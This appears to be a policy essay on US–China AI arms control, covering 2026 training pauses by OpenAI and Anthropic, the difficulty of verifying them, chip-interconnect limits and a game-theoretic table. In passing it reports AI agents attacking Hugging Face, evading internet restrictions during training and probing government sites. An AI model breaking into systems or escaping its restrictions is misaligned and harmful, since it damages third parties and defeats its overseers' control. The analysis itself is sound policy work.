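American companies paused some of their AI work three times in 2026, a test of whether such restraint can serve as a costly signal.

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause, announced on 18 August, in one part of the training of its latest models. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reported that the company had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

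In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced this to an agent that had evaded internet restrictions during training on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government sites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident it had added enough safeguards.

The pauses are weak evidence of American aims, although they probably disadvantaged the companies by delaying work during a close commercial race. A company whose agents had broken into other people's systems would want to stop and fix the problem whether its government sought peace or dominance. The government had not ordered the pauses, and the companies could end them at any time. Better safeguards might even make their models more useful to the armed forces.

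They were also hard to check from outside. A company can stop training a model while still serving customers from the same data centre, so a satellite image might look unchanged. Companies also rent computing power from one another. The available evidence is indirect. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* has to estimate leading developers' computing use from power disclosures, financial filings, analysts' figures and its own work on data centres. A power meter might have detected some training, but it could not have shown which model the company was training or whether the pause covered it.

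China may still have learned something useful from the pauses. They suggested that two leading American developers took the risk of losing control seriously enough to interrupt their work, which is some evidence of the shared fear that Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on. They also made it a little easier to believe that the agents' intrusions were accidents, although a government could order a pause to disguise a deliberate attack.

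A stronger signal would be a step that greatly hinders a state seeking dominance but barely hinders one seeking only safety. One candidate is Scher and Thiergart's proposal to limit how fast data can flow between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could keep fast connections to one another but have only slow ones to the rest of the data centre. They could still answer users' questions efficiently, but they could not easily join a very large training run. If a government imposed this limit on some of its best data centres and let inspectors confirm it, it would give up training capacity while its companies kept much of their business. The owner could later restore the fast connections, so inspectors would have to keep checking.

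### Private builders, the missing unit and a lasting lead

In 1922 governments owned the fleets they offered to reduce. By contrast, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A rival state cannot treat one company's decision as a promise by the United States. A law limiting these companies would be a clearer signal than a voluntary pause, because the government would have to overcome their opposition to pass it and Congress would have to act again to repeal it. However, private ownership makes monitoring easier, because American companies disclose a good deal to investors and local authorities.

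The naval powers could also compare their fleets in tons. AI has partial measures, such as H100-equivalents. By that measure, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger at 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. A model trained at Horinger would not necessarily be 7 per cent as capable, because developers can get more from the same chips by improving their methods. Daley also notes that some models gain new abilities when they use more computation to answer a question, without another training run. A ratio like 5:5:3 could therefore limit chips without keeping the balance of AI power fixed.

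This problem is serious but might not prevent an agreement. Britain and the United States settled their cruiser dispute without a common formula, and governments could likewise bargain over particular data centres. They would have to revise the terms often, and each side would worry that the other's methods were improving faster.

The possibility of a lasting lead is a greater obstacle. A navy's rival could eventually match an extra battleship, but the first country to build superintelligence might keep its lead. Daley argues that a leading country that expected to stay ahead would have little reason to accept monitoring, because early warning would help the country behind. Brookings Institution researcher Kyle Chan, quoted by The Straits Times, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead has made him more willing to talk to China about AI. But talks reveal much less than monitoring does,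 and Chan considers an arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

The table shows how much depends on the value of winning. It changes the value of racing alone in Katzke and Futerman's example and keeps their other figures.

| Value of racing alone | Confidence in the rival's restraint needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 2, as in their example | More than 11% |
| 6 | More than 20% |
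| 9 | More than 50% |
| 12 | No level is enough |

The government in the last row prefers winning to mutual restraint, so even perfect monitoring would not persuade it to hold back. Monitoring can reassure a government that fears a race, but a government that expects to win the race, keep control of the result and stay ahead would need a different reason to stop.
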